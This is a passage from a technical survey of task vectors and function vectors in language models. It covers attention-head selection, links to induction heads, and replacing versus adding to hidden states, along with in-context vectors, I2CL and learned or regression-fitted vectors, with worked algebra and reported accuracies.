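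These percentages are best read as the share of the model's ICL successes that the vector reproduces. Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so ICL would score 100% on them. If a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations, and 46 of those 80 with the vector, the reported figure is 46/80, or 57.5%. If the vector fails on the other 20 queries, its ordinary accuracy is 46%. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues also ran the test without the filter, and accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks.

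The filter matters for comparisons with Hendel and colleagues, who report ordinary accuracy. Their 76% for LLaMA 7B is about 90% of the model's accuracy with demonstrations. That 90% is more comparable to GPT-J's 57.5%, but the two figures can't be used to rank the methods because the models, tasks and prompt formats differ. Hendel and colleagues also searched for the best layer, whereas the results in the table come from a fixed layer in each model.

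### Heads that act together

Scoring heads one at a time works well if they contribute independently, but it can fail when their effects depend on each other. Suppose one head encodes that the output is a colour typical of the input, another encodes that the input is a kind of food, and later layers need both. Replacing either output alone might raise the probability of "Yellow" from 0.10 to 0.11, while replacing both raises it to 0.60. Each head then has a CIE of only 0.01 and may not be selected, although their joint effect is 0.50. Redundant heads have the opposite problem, since each scores highly alone but including both adds little over including one.

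Todd and colleagues' results suggest that the AIEs of individual heads are a poor guide to how well the summed function vector works. The highest AIE of any head is about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, yet the function vector works much better in Llama 2 70B. That vector combines ten times as many heads, so many small effects may add up, whether or not the heads interact.

Patching several heads at once directly tests whether they are sufficient as a group. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ranked heads by their individual effects and then patched the top k together, for k up to 30. A handful of the top-ranked heads recovered most of the behaviour, while the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Ranking heads individually can therefore find a sufficient group, but this test can't rule out that a pair of low-ranked heads would also have worked.

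*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without any patching, by the size of the difference between a head's average output on a task and its average output on general text. In GPT-J, this method selects mostly the same heads as AIE. In Gemma 2 2B, the two selections overlap little, and neither gives consistently better vectors. Subtracting the average for general text is essential, because ranking heads by the raw size of their average output selected heads like head 3 in the example above, and the resulting vector for capitals never produced a correct answer.

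Heads can also work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on prompts that label pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeds 7. Some task-sensitive heads supported the right label, and others suppressed it. In one setting with Pythia 410M, removing the supporting heads lowered log P(right) − log P(wrong) by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups at once left it unchanged, so that test alone would have wrongly suggested that these heads didn't matter.

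Removing only the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. But the models' original accuracy was only 55 to 61%, where guessing gives about 50%, so the finding may not carry over to tasks that a model has mastered. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, whose signed score would rank a consistently suppressing head near the bottom.

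Averaging over tasks is the weaker point of the AIE. The heads that suppressed the right label for one rule family helped Pythia 410M with antonyms, where removing them lowered the score (logit) of the correct antonym by 1.56. A head that helps with some tasks and hurts others can have an AIE near zero and be left out of every function vector, including those it would improve. Choosing heads separately for each task avoids this but requires a new search each time.

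Adding more heads doesn't reliably compensate for a poor ranking either. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the same scoring to OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL-4B, two models that process images as well as text, with tasks such as naming the object above another one. Accuracy peaked at about 6 to 12 heads and then fell as they added more.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

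Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning (ICL) involved induction heads. If a token A was followed by B earlier in the prompt, an induction head at the next A attends to B and raises the probability that the model outputs B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads play a major role in ICL generally, not only in literal copying.

In the colour prompt, induction heads and function-vector heads can look alike. The final arrow has appeared twice before, followed by "Red" and "Green", so an induction head at that position would attend to those two words, as function-vector heads do. Copying either word would give the wrong answer for corn. To separate the two kinds, Todd and colleagues measured attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain a pattern to copy but no task. Three of GPT-J's top ten function-vector heads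 also behaved like induction heads on these sequences, but several others didn't.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each head received an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, which is its AIE. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores are still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. This fits the mixed results in GPT-J.

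To test whether ordinary ICL depends on these heads, they then removed heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models.

Because the scores are correlated, they repeated the experiment, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Much of the earlier evidence for induction heads may therefore come from heads that are both kinds. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds mattered about equally.

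A difference in measurement explains most of the remaining disagreement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured ICL by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which tests a different ability from inferring a task from ten demonstrations. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found induction heads more important than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights.

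In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone, which a head stops using once it has learned the more effective mechanism. This fits the fact that accuracy with demonstrations starts to rise when induction heads appear, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Their other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads that show little induction damages performance. They favour the first conjecture, but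 watching heads change during training can't show that one mechanism depends on the other. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Newer models and the failure in Gemma 3

Researchers have since extracted function vectors from many newer models, often with changes to the method. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) located the heads in Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion weights and in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, as a first step towards separating each demonstration's contribution. *AlgoTrace* (2025) used 20 heads in Llama 3 8B, 35 in Phi-4 and its reasoning version, and 35 to 45 in Qwen models.

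Researchers still choose the number of heads by judgement. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 heads for all its Llama models, including Llama 2 7B, for which Todd and colleagues had used 20. Some researchers also change the scoring. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), which covers GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, scores heads by the gain on zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled ones. This also gives higher scores to heads that convey only the format or the type of answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found almost no overlap between the top heads by AIE and those that represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats, so a high score does not mean that a head's output is a general representation of the concept.

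This method doesn't always work. In Yin and Steinhardt's tests on shuffled prompts, function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the 12 models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suspect its heads are too small, since each uses vectors of 80 numbers, compared with 128 in comparable models. But function vectors did work in GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion weights), whose heads use only 64 numbers, so head size alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

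A more important failure occurred in Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, chose heads separately for each task and obtained working function vectors from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. In Gemma 3, with 16 to 80 heads depending on model size, they couldn't get function vectors to restore performance on any task with zero-shot prompts. Task vectors of the kind Hendel and colleagues introduced did work in the same models. With 32 demonstrations, these vectors fell below half of ICL accuracy at all three model sizes on only two of 14 simple tasks, both involving counting.

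Gemma 3 normalises its internal vectors in its own way, and its hidden states grow larger from layer to layer. Li, Campbell and colleagues suspect that an unscaled function vector may therefore be too small to have an effect in later layers. Overwriting a hidden state avoids the problem because the copied state already has the usual size for its layer.

The length of function vectors varies widely between model families. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measured an average length of about 280 in Gemma 2, compared with 16 to 21 in Llama models and 10 to 13 in Mistral models. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who did get function vectors to work in Gemma 2, tried multiplying them by a range of factors at different layers and kept the best combination. The same search in Gemma 3 would show whether the vectors there are just too small or the selected heads don't carry enough information about the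 task.

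## Replacing a hidden state or adding to it

In Gemma 3, a copied hidden state worked where a function vector failed. The two experiments differed both in the vector they used and in how they changed the existing state at the reasoning token. Hendel and colleagues replace that state, while Todd and colleagues add to it. This affects how much information about the query remains after the injection.

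### Four operations on one state

Let h be the hidden state at the arrow after "Corn", at the layer of the injection, and let v be the task vector. Let s be the state at the arrow after the pseudo sample "Plum" when demonstrations precede it, and z a state at the same layer from a run without demonstrations. There are four common ways to compute the new state h′:

- Replacement: h′ = v
- Raw addition: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength
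- Weighted mix: h′ = (1 − γ)h + γv, with γ between 0 and 1
- Difference addition: h′ = h + (s − z)

In the first three, v is often s itself or an average of several such states. Difference addition turns into replacement if z is the state of the real query, because then z = h and h + (s − h) = s. For any other z, rearranging the terms gives

h + (s − z) = s + (h − z)

so the result differs from replacement with s by exactly h − z.

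The identity helps in reading the literature, which often describes replacement as addition. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* defines the vector of Hendel and colleagues as the state with demonstrations minus the zero-shot state of the real query, and then adds it to that zero-shot state. This is the case z = h, so it describes the original experiment correctly. But the difference has to be computed afresh for every query, because adding one query's difference to another query's state would be a different experiment. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* describes task vectors as something added to the activations, and credits both Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues with discovering them.

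Suppose that hidden states had only two entries, with h = (2, 1), s = (5, 3) and z = (1, 2). With v = s, α = 1 and γ = ½, the operations give these results:

| Operation | New state | Length | Angle to the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 26.6° |
| Replacement | (5, 3) | 5.83 | 31.0° |
| Raw addition | (7, 4) | 8.06 | 29.7° |
| Half mix | (3.5, 2) | 4.03 | 29.7° |
| Difference addition | (6, 2) | 6.32 | 18.4° |

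The half mix is half the raw sum, so the two point in the same direction. In general, dividing h + αv by 1 + α gives a weighted mix with γ = α/(1 + α), so every raw addition with a positive α differs from the corresponding mix only in length.

In Llama, GPT-J and similar models, each attention or feed-forward block works on a copy of the hidden state that the model has rescaled to a standard size. The next layer's attention heads therefore add the same vector to the raw sum as to the half mix, but that vector has more effect on a shorter state. If the vector is (0, 2), it turns the half mix by 19 degrees and the raw sum by only 11. An oversized state therefore reduces the effect of everything that later layers add.

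Real hidden states from the same layer usually have more similar lengths than h and s do here. If h and v both have length r, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, their sum has length r√(2 + 2c) and the half mix (h + v)/2 has length r√((1 + c)/2). For c = 0.9, the sum is nearly twice as long as h, at 1.95r, while the half mix is about as long as h, at 0.97r.

### What survives of the query

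A simplified model shows what each operation does to the query. Suppose that the state at the arrow is a sum of three parts: b, which is common to all such arrows; t, which comes from the demonstrations; and q, which the arrow has gathered from the word before it. Take z from the prompt "Plum →". Then

h = b + q(Corn)

s = b + t + q(Plum)

z = b + q(Plum)

and the four operations, with the same settings as before, give:

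| Operation | New state |
|---|---|
| Replacement | b + t + q(Plum) |
| Raw addition | 2b + t + q(Corn) + q(Plum) |
| Half mix | b + ½t + ½q(Corn) + ½q(Plum) |
| Difference addition | b + t + q(Corn) |

If hidden states were simple sums of contributions from the demonstrations and the query, adding the difference would produce exactly the state that the arrow would have had with the demonstrations and the real query. It would also remove the trace of the pseudo sample. In real models, the demonstrations can change what the arrow picks up from the query, so the difference measured on "Plum" may be wrong for "Corn".

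A function vector is an attempt to isolate t, so it is suited to addition. If v = t, then h + v is also b + t + q(Corn). Overwriting the state with t alone would discard b, which later layers may depend on.

Replacing the hidden state with s discards q(Corn) and inserts q(Plum). The replacement can still work because later layers can retrieve "Corn" again through attention. The later the injection, the fewer layers remain to do this. An injection at the last layer leaves none, so the last-layer baseline that Su and colleagues used for Alzheimer's detection was a poor test of task vectors.

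Raw addition at the last layer keeps h but has a limit of its own. Write W for the matrix that turns the final state into token scores. If the injection comes after any final rescaling, the scores are

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

so a fixed v changes the score of each token by the same amount for every query. It could raise all colours above all other words, but it would favour the same colours for corn as for tomatoes. Any difference between the two would have to come from the zero-shot scores.

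Kwon and colleagues avoid this limit by calculating a separate vector for each query and injecting it at the final hidden state. Their target is the query's own state with demonstrations minus its state without them, which is again the case z = h. Computing this difference directly would require running the demonstrations for every query, so they estimate it from the zero-shot state.

Replacement has a further problem when an answer is several tokens long. After the model generates the first token, it predicts the next one from that token's position. Overwriting the hidden state there in a middle layer would remove the token's identity from all later layers, since no earlier position contains it. Addition doesn't have this problem. In tests on ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues add the function vector at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generates.

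### An averaged state in GPT-J

Todd and colleagues used raw addition when they added the averaged antonym state to GPT-J. They also tested averaged states on the six tasks they used for function vectors. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Vector added | Zero-shot | Shuffled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| Averaged state | 9.5 | 79.5 |
| Function vector | 57.5 | 90.8 |

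The averaged state provided almost four-fifths of the function vector's gain on shuffled prompts but less than a tenth on zero-shot queries. The result on shuffled prompts shows that the average contains usable information about the task, so a lack of such information does not explain the zero-shot failure.

One possible explanation comes from the simplified model, in which adding a whole state counts b twice, so t has only about half its usual weight after rescaling. That may be enough for shuffled prompts, which need only the rule, but too little for bare queries. The layer may also have been a poor choice. Todd and colleagues may have added the averaged state at layer 9, as they did function vectors, rather than at layer 12, where it had reached 24.3% on antonyms.

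Hendel and colleagues obtained much higher accuracies by replacement, but these aren't comparable to either this 9.5% or the function-vector results. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and Hendel and colleagues used single states where Todd and colleagues used averages. The gap therefore doesn't show that replacement is the better operation.

### Tests that change only the operation

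These two papers don't allow a direct comparison of replacement and addition, but Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) made one in *ELICIT*. They extracted hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations and injected the same vectors by replacement and by raw addition at several strengths. They tested both methods on 20 classification and multiple-choice tasks in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B. They also measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia during the injection.

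Raising α improved accuracy on the tasks but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Wang, Yan and colleagues judged the best compromise to be h + 2v, which performed well across many tasks with little damage to general prediction. They show the comparison only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the advantage over replacement is.

At a strength of 2, the result h + 2v could be almost three times as long as a normal state, but by the formula above it points in the same direction as a mix with γ = ⅔. One-third of that mix is still the query's own state, which replacement would have removed.

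This success seems to conflict with the 9.5% in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues also added whole states. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Wang, Yan and colleagues put a task template before each query because the models couldn't answer properly without one. The vector therefore had less to convey than on a bare query, as with the shuffled prompts in GPT-J. They also chose the best layer for each task. Their result supports addition when queries come with some guidance, but it doesn't show whether adding or replacing works better without it.

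In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of combining a vector with the model's own activations. Their method, I2CL, modifies the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks rather than changing the hidden state directly. It runs the model on each demonstration separately and averages each block's last-token output across the demonstrations. On a new query, it combines each average, v, with the same block's output, a, at every token in every layer.

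The method fits the coefficients by gradient descent on the demonstrations. Its standard form has four coefficients per layer, or 128 in total for Llama 2 7B. The table gives that model's average accuracy on nine text-classification tasks.

| Combination | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| a alone (zero-shot) | 58.1 |
| a + λv, with λ > 0 | 63.6 |
| β[(1 − λ)a + λv], with β > 0 | 71.4 |
| βa + λv, without restrictions | 75.1 |
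| Demonstrations in the prompt | 76.4 |

Letting the query's own activations, a, shrink brought a larger gain than keeping them at full size and adding v. Li, Xu and colleagues say the unrestricted form does better because it can scale a and v separately and can subtract as well as add. Algebraically, only the second reason can hold, because the scaled mix's two free numbers can already produce any pair of positive coefficients. The last 3.7 points must come from negative coefficients, or from the unrestricted form being easier to fit. The fitted coefficients do change sign between layers.

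These results don't transfer directly to hidden states. When Li, Xu and colleagues applied their method to the hidden states of every layer, accuracy was 56.8%, slightly below zero-shot. They attribute this to an accumulation effect. A hidden state contains the outputs of all the layers below it, so adding one at every layer counts the early outputs repeatedly, which doesn't happen with block outputs.

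The method also depends heavily on fitting the coefficients. Pairing the demonstration inputs with random labels made little difference to the averaged vectors, but fitting the coefficients with random labels undermined the method, so some of the information about the task is in the coefficients. Neither this comparison nor the one in *ELICIT* includes difference addition with a z taken from the bare pseudo sample, although the simplified model supports using it.

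### Strength and length

The value of α means little without the length of v. Because function vectors differ so much in length between model families, α = 1 can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which examines whether models can report changes to their own hidden states, uses a more comparable scale. It injects

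h′ = h + α r v̂

where r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and v̂ is a vector of length 1. With α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical state.

On this scale, if h has the typical length and v̂ is at right angles to it, the addition turns the state by an angle whose tangent is α. A strength of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees, while a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. If v̂ points mostly along h, the same α changes the direction less and the length more.

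### In-Context Vectors

One way to keep a hidden state within its usual range after adding a vector is to rescale it to its original length. *In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this at every token and every layer.

1. Run the model separately on the input xᵢ and the output yᵢ of each demonstration, and join the last-token hidden states of all the layers into two long vectors, H(xᵢ) and H(yᵢ).
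2. Take the difference Dᵢ = H(yᵢ) − H(xᵢ).
3. Find the vector u of length 1 that maximises (1/k) Σᵢ (u·Dᵢ)² over the k demonstrations. This is the first principal direction of the differences.
4. Cut u into one segment uₗ for each layer l.

During a new run, they change each hidden state h in layer l in two steps:

h̃ = h + λuₗ

h′ = h̃ · ‖h‖ / ‖h̃‖

The square in step 3 gives u and −u the same score, so the maximisation doesn't determine which way the vector points. The vector has to point from inputs to outputs for the model to perform the task.

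In the two-dimensional example, adding (5, 3) to (2, 1) gave (7, 4). Rescaling this sum to the length of h gives about (1.94, 1.11) and keeps its direction. Even with rescaling, the query's contribution disappears as λ grows, because h′ approaches uₗ scaled to the length of h.

Liu, Ye and colleagues justify the addition by looking at how demonstrations affect a single attention head. Let w be the share of attention that a token gives to the query's tokens, and 1 − w the share it gives to the demonstrations. If A_Q and A_D are the head's outputs from attending only to the query or only to the demonstrations, its actual output is

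wA_Q + (1 − w)A_D = A_Q + (1 − w)(A_D − A_Q)

Demonstrations thus shift the output the head would have produced from the query alone. But both w and A_D depend on the attending token, whereas an in-context vector is the same for every token and query. The equation therefore makes a shift plausible, but it does not show that one fixed shift is enough.

The differences Dᵢ compare an output with its input, not a prompt with demonstrations and one without, so the method suits tasks that rewrite a text in another style. Liu, Ye and colleagues used it to make comments less offensive and to change a text's sentiment or formality. They report better results than with demonstrations in the prompt or with light fine-tuning. Using the vector, Falcon-7B turned "Have you killed Tybalt?" into "Hast thou slain Tybalt?", whereas with demonstrations in the prompt it kept the modern verb "killed". Subtracting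 the vector reverses a task, for example making formal text informal.

On classification, replacement and in-context vectors perform about equally well on average. Li, Xu and colleagues used both as baselines for I2CL, and across nine tasks the replacement method of Hendel and colleagues averaged 66.2% and in-context vectors 64.4%. In-context vectors did better on all four tasks about sentiment or emotion, and replacement did better on the other five, which included news topics and question types. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, replacement scored 89.5% and in-context vectors 73.6%. The two methods also use different vectors, so the choice between replacing and adding may not explain this pattern by itself.

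### Function vectors against in-context vectors

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division. It calls function vectors "bottom-up" because the method starts from individual attention heads, and in-context vectors "top-down" because the method starts from the overall pattern of activations. The paper compared the two, mainly in Llama 2-Chat 7B, on four functional tasks that required an exact answer (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalisation) and two behavioural tasks (making toxic sentences harmless and turning negative reviews positive).

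Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four functional tasks, even though the team tuned the strength and the number of demonstrations only for the latter. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8% without a vector, 97.1% with the function vector and 66.5% with the best in-context vector.

That last figure depended on the choice of contrast. The in-context vector reached only 25.9% when it was built from plain pairs of inputs and outputs. The better version compared a question and its right answer with the same question followed by a few random words. The question and the format largely cancelled out in the difference because both texts shared them. For the same reason, z in difference addition should resemble s in everything except the task.

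In-context vectors did better on the behavioural tasks. In one set of results for negative reviews, they raised the share of positive outputs from 23.8% to 86.5%, while function vectors lowered it to 15.4%. But in-context vectors also made the text much more repetitive. A measure of variety in short word sequences fell from 3.52 to 2.37, and the team excluded outputs that scored 2.0 or below. Vectors from plain input–output pairs gave more fluent text but had a weaker effect.

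Brumley and colleagues suggest that only a few attention heads control an exact task such as naming capitals, while a change of tone involves much more of the model. In their data, function vectors worked best on tasks where the top 20 heads had a large total causal effect. That effect was large for naming capitals and small for detoxification.

The comparison was less fair to function vectors on behavioural tasks. The team added them at layer 11, as Todd and colleagues had, and didn't tune their strength because attempts to do so produced incoherent text. Moving the function vector to a middle layer improved average behavioural performance by 10.4%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.4%. The experiment shows that the best place to add a vector depends on the task, but it can't show whether addition is better than replacement because both methods add a vector.

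### Layers and token positions

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* varied where the vectors were injected, for both replacement and addition. The replacement vectors were hidden states copied from prompts with a different query, and the added vectors were function vectors. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy, in per cent, over seven tasks.

| Place of injection | Copied state, replacement | Function vector, addition |
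|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 18.0 | 31.9 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Last token, middle layer, eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 |

Replacing a hidden state and adding to it work equally well at the usual injection site. Their results differ when the injection covers more tokens or layers, which is consistent with the algebra of the two operations. Replacing the hidden states of the last five tokens can overwrite the query with parts of another query, so later layers can no longer use it. Addition keeps the original hidden states in the sum, and its accuracy falls much less.

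Over many layers, the order reverses. Each replacement at the last token erases the previous one, and no later token can attend to the earlier versions. Replacing at every fourth layer therefore has the same effect as replacing only at the highest of those layers, where replacement works poorly. Added vectors accumulate, and because the experiment added the same function vector at each chosen layer, the later states contain several copies of it.

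With eight demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored just under 80% without injection. Adding a function vector lowered the score by about five points, and replacing the hidden state lowered it by more than 20. The overwritten state had already combined the demonstrations with the real query, and the state that replaced it came from a different query.

Adding at many layers and tokens can work if the method controls the total change. The in-context vector method restores each state's length after the addition, and Brumley and colleagues found that it always worked less well when applied at fewer layers. I2CL fits its coefficients for all the layers together. It reached 75.1% when injecting at every layer, compared with 58.2% for the first third of the layers, 64.1% for the middle third and 64.0% for the last. Injecting only at the last token gave 66.8%, which was better than the first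 token (62.1%) or a random one (59.9%) but well below injecting at all tokens.

Replacing the hidden states at several tokens is safer if those tokens carry no content. For prompts that contain demonstrations, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) overwrites the state at each arrow with a separate vector and does not overwrite the states at the words between arrows.

Function vectors also stop working in late layers, and loss of the query can't explain this, because adding a vector keeps the query. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Todd and colleagues found that the effect dropped at around layers 20 to 25. In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, it fell sharply after layer 48. The model evidently needs several more layers to turn the vector into an answer. Vectors trained by gradient descent for a late layer still have some effect there, so addition itself isn't the obstacle.

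## Vectors fitted by training or regression

Extraction uses the vector that the demonstrations produce. Fitting instead adjusts the vector until the model answers correctly, or until its predictions match those it makes with demonstrations in the prompt. Fitted vectors usually give much higher accuracy than extracted ones, but they are weaker evidence about in-context learning because fitting can supply information that the model never drew from demonstrations.

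### Learned task vectors

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* treats the vector θ as a set of trainable numbers and keeps the model frozen. The method adds θ to the hidden state at the last token of a zero-shot prompt, and gradient descent adjusts θ to minimise

ℓ(θ) = −log P(y | x, θ)

averaged over labelled queries x with correct answers y. The loss is 0.69 if the right answer has a probability of one half, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. For an answer of several tokens, the loss uses their average log-probability. In the standard setting, the prompt never contains demonstrations, even during training.

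The learned vector θ, injected at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37.8% for a copied hidden state and 37.3% for a function vector. Learned vectors did better at every layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. At layer 16, the learned vector also did slightly better than eight demonstrations in the prompt, which gave just under 80%.

The team also trained vectors for other places, one for each combination of token and layer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

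| Place of injection | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 83.5 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 78.4 | 36.0 | 75.3 |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 86.4 | 87.2 | 75.6 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 82.4 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 51.4 | 53.3 | 48.8 |
| Last token, middle layer, eight demonstrations in the prompt | 84.6 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
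| No injection, eight demonstrations in the prompt | just under 80 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vector worked almost as well at the fourth token as at the last, although neither extracted vector had reached even 3% accuracy at the fourth. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the learned vector lost more than half its accuracy at the fourth token, so how freely one can choose the position depends on the model. Training vectors for five tokens at every fourth layer lowered accuracy to about 50% in all three models, mainly because of the tasks on capitals, capitalisation and antonyms. The team suspects overfitting, which is plausible because this setting has some 160,000 trainable numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and the whole capitals dataset has 197 examples.

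A vector trained on prompts with eight demonstrations raised accuracy above that of the demonstrations alone in all three models. Extracted vectors had lowered accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the advantage comes from having more data. For antonyms, the team used 240 labelled examples for training and another 160 to decide when to stop, while the ICL prompt contained eight. The 83.5% therefore shows what one vector can do when hundreds of labels are available, not that it can compress eight demonstrations without loss. Someone with that many labels could also fine-tune the model.

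In that role, the method trains few parameters and takes little time. On SST-2, the film-review task, training 4,096 numbers at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave 92.9% accuracy. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, gave 91.6%, but in this comparison it trained only 8,192 numbers in one layer, far fewer than usual. Training and evaluating a learned vector on SST-2 took about a minute. The main drawback is memory, because gradient descent has to keep intermediate results from the layers it passes back through. Memory use peaked at 43.6 GB during training, compared with 16.4 GB when the model only answers queries.

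### What training leaves unexplained

Hendel and colleagues describe in-context learning as T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), where A computes a task vector from the demonstrations S and f applies it to the query x. A learned task vector tests only f. If it succeeds, it shows that the frozen layers can perform the task when given a suitable vector, but not that the model produces that vector or a similar one when it reads demonstrations.

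*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* offers some evidence of a connection between learned vectors and in-context learning (ICL). Injecting a learned vector moved the hidden states in later layers closer to those of an ICL run on several measures, such as alignment with the label words. The team concludes that the vectors capture the essence of ICL. However, anything that makes the model choose the right label will raise such measures near the output. A better test would be to remove the learned vector's direction from the hidden states of an ordinary ICL run and check whether accuracy falls.

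### Fitting only the strengths

Implicit In-Context Learning (I2CL) keeps a closer link to the demonstrations, because training only sets how strongly to apply the averages taken from them. In full, the update at layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (λₗᵃ āₗ + βₗᵃ aₗ) + (λₗᵐ m̄ₗ + βₗᵐ mₗ)

where aₗ and mₗ are the attention and feed-forward outputs for the query, and āₗ and m̄ₗ are their averages over the demonstrations. Setting every λ to 0 and every β to 1 gives the unmodified model. Li, Xu and colleagues start from λ = 0.1 and β = 1, then minimise the same kind of loss as for learned task vectors on the demonstrations themselves, so the method needs no further labels.

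Adding random noise to the hidden states during fitting raised average accuracy on the nine tasks in Llama 2 7B from 72.2% to 75.1%, but ten times as much noise cut it to 40.5%. Each entry of the smaller noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 times the length of the hidden state, so over 4,096 entries the noise is about 6% as long as the state. The larger noise is about 64% as long, which explains the drop in accuracy.

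The fit takes one to two minutes on a single A100 GPU, and the strengths it finds also work with averages from new demonstrations of the same task. Given the same few examples, LoRA reached 73.2% with 4.2 million trainable parameters, while I2CL has only 128. I2CL was less sensitive than ICL to poor demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues drew 20 sets of demonstrations and picked the one that gave ICL its lowest accuracy. That set lowered ICL accuracy by about 7 points and I2CL accuracy by 0.5.

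*ELICIT*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues, selects whole vectors from a library of hidden states extracted for many tasks. For each query, a retriever looks for a similar stored task, and the system injects that task's vector. The user doesn't have to name the task or supply demonstrations. The retriever is the weak point because a wrong match could do real harm. Hendel and colleagues found that an injected vector can override demonstrations of a different task.

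### Matching the predictions made with demonstrations

A vector can also be fitted without labels for the training queries, by matching the model's behavior when demonstrations are present. Kwon and colleagues start from d_NTP (NTP stands for next-token probability), the divergence they used to compare extractions. It measures how far the label probabilities with the vector are from those with demonstrations, averaged over queries. A query contributes zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If demonstrations give "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, while the vector gives 0.6 and 0.4, the query contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

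Minimising d_NTP directly would take gradient descent, so Kwon and colleagues minimise something simpler. Write h₀ for the query's final hidden state without demonstrations and h_ICL for the one with them. If h₀ + v equals h_ICL, the predictions are identical too. More generally, they prove that

d_NTP ≤ C₁C₂ √( 𝔼ₓ ‖h_ICL − h₀ − v‖² )

C₁ limits how much the scoring matrix can stretch the gap between two hidden states, and C₂ limits how much the step from scores to log-probabilities can stretch it further. The divergence is a weighted average of differences in log-probability, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The last step holds because an average is never larger than the root mean square. The bound can be loose, since it includes errors in every direction of the hidden state, even directions that don't affect the labels.

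Kwon and colleagues then assume that v is a linear function of the zero-shot state, v = Wh₀. They run N unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations. The columns of a matrix H are the zero-shot states, and the columns of Y are the differences h_ICL − h₀. Ridge regression looks for the W that minimises

J(W) = ‖Y − WH‖² + λ‖W‖²

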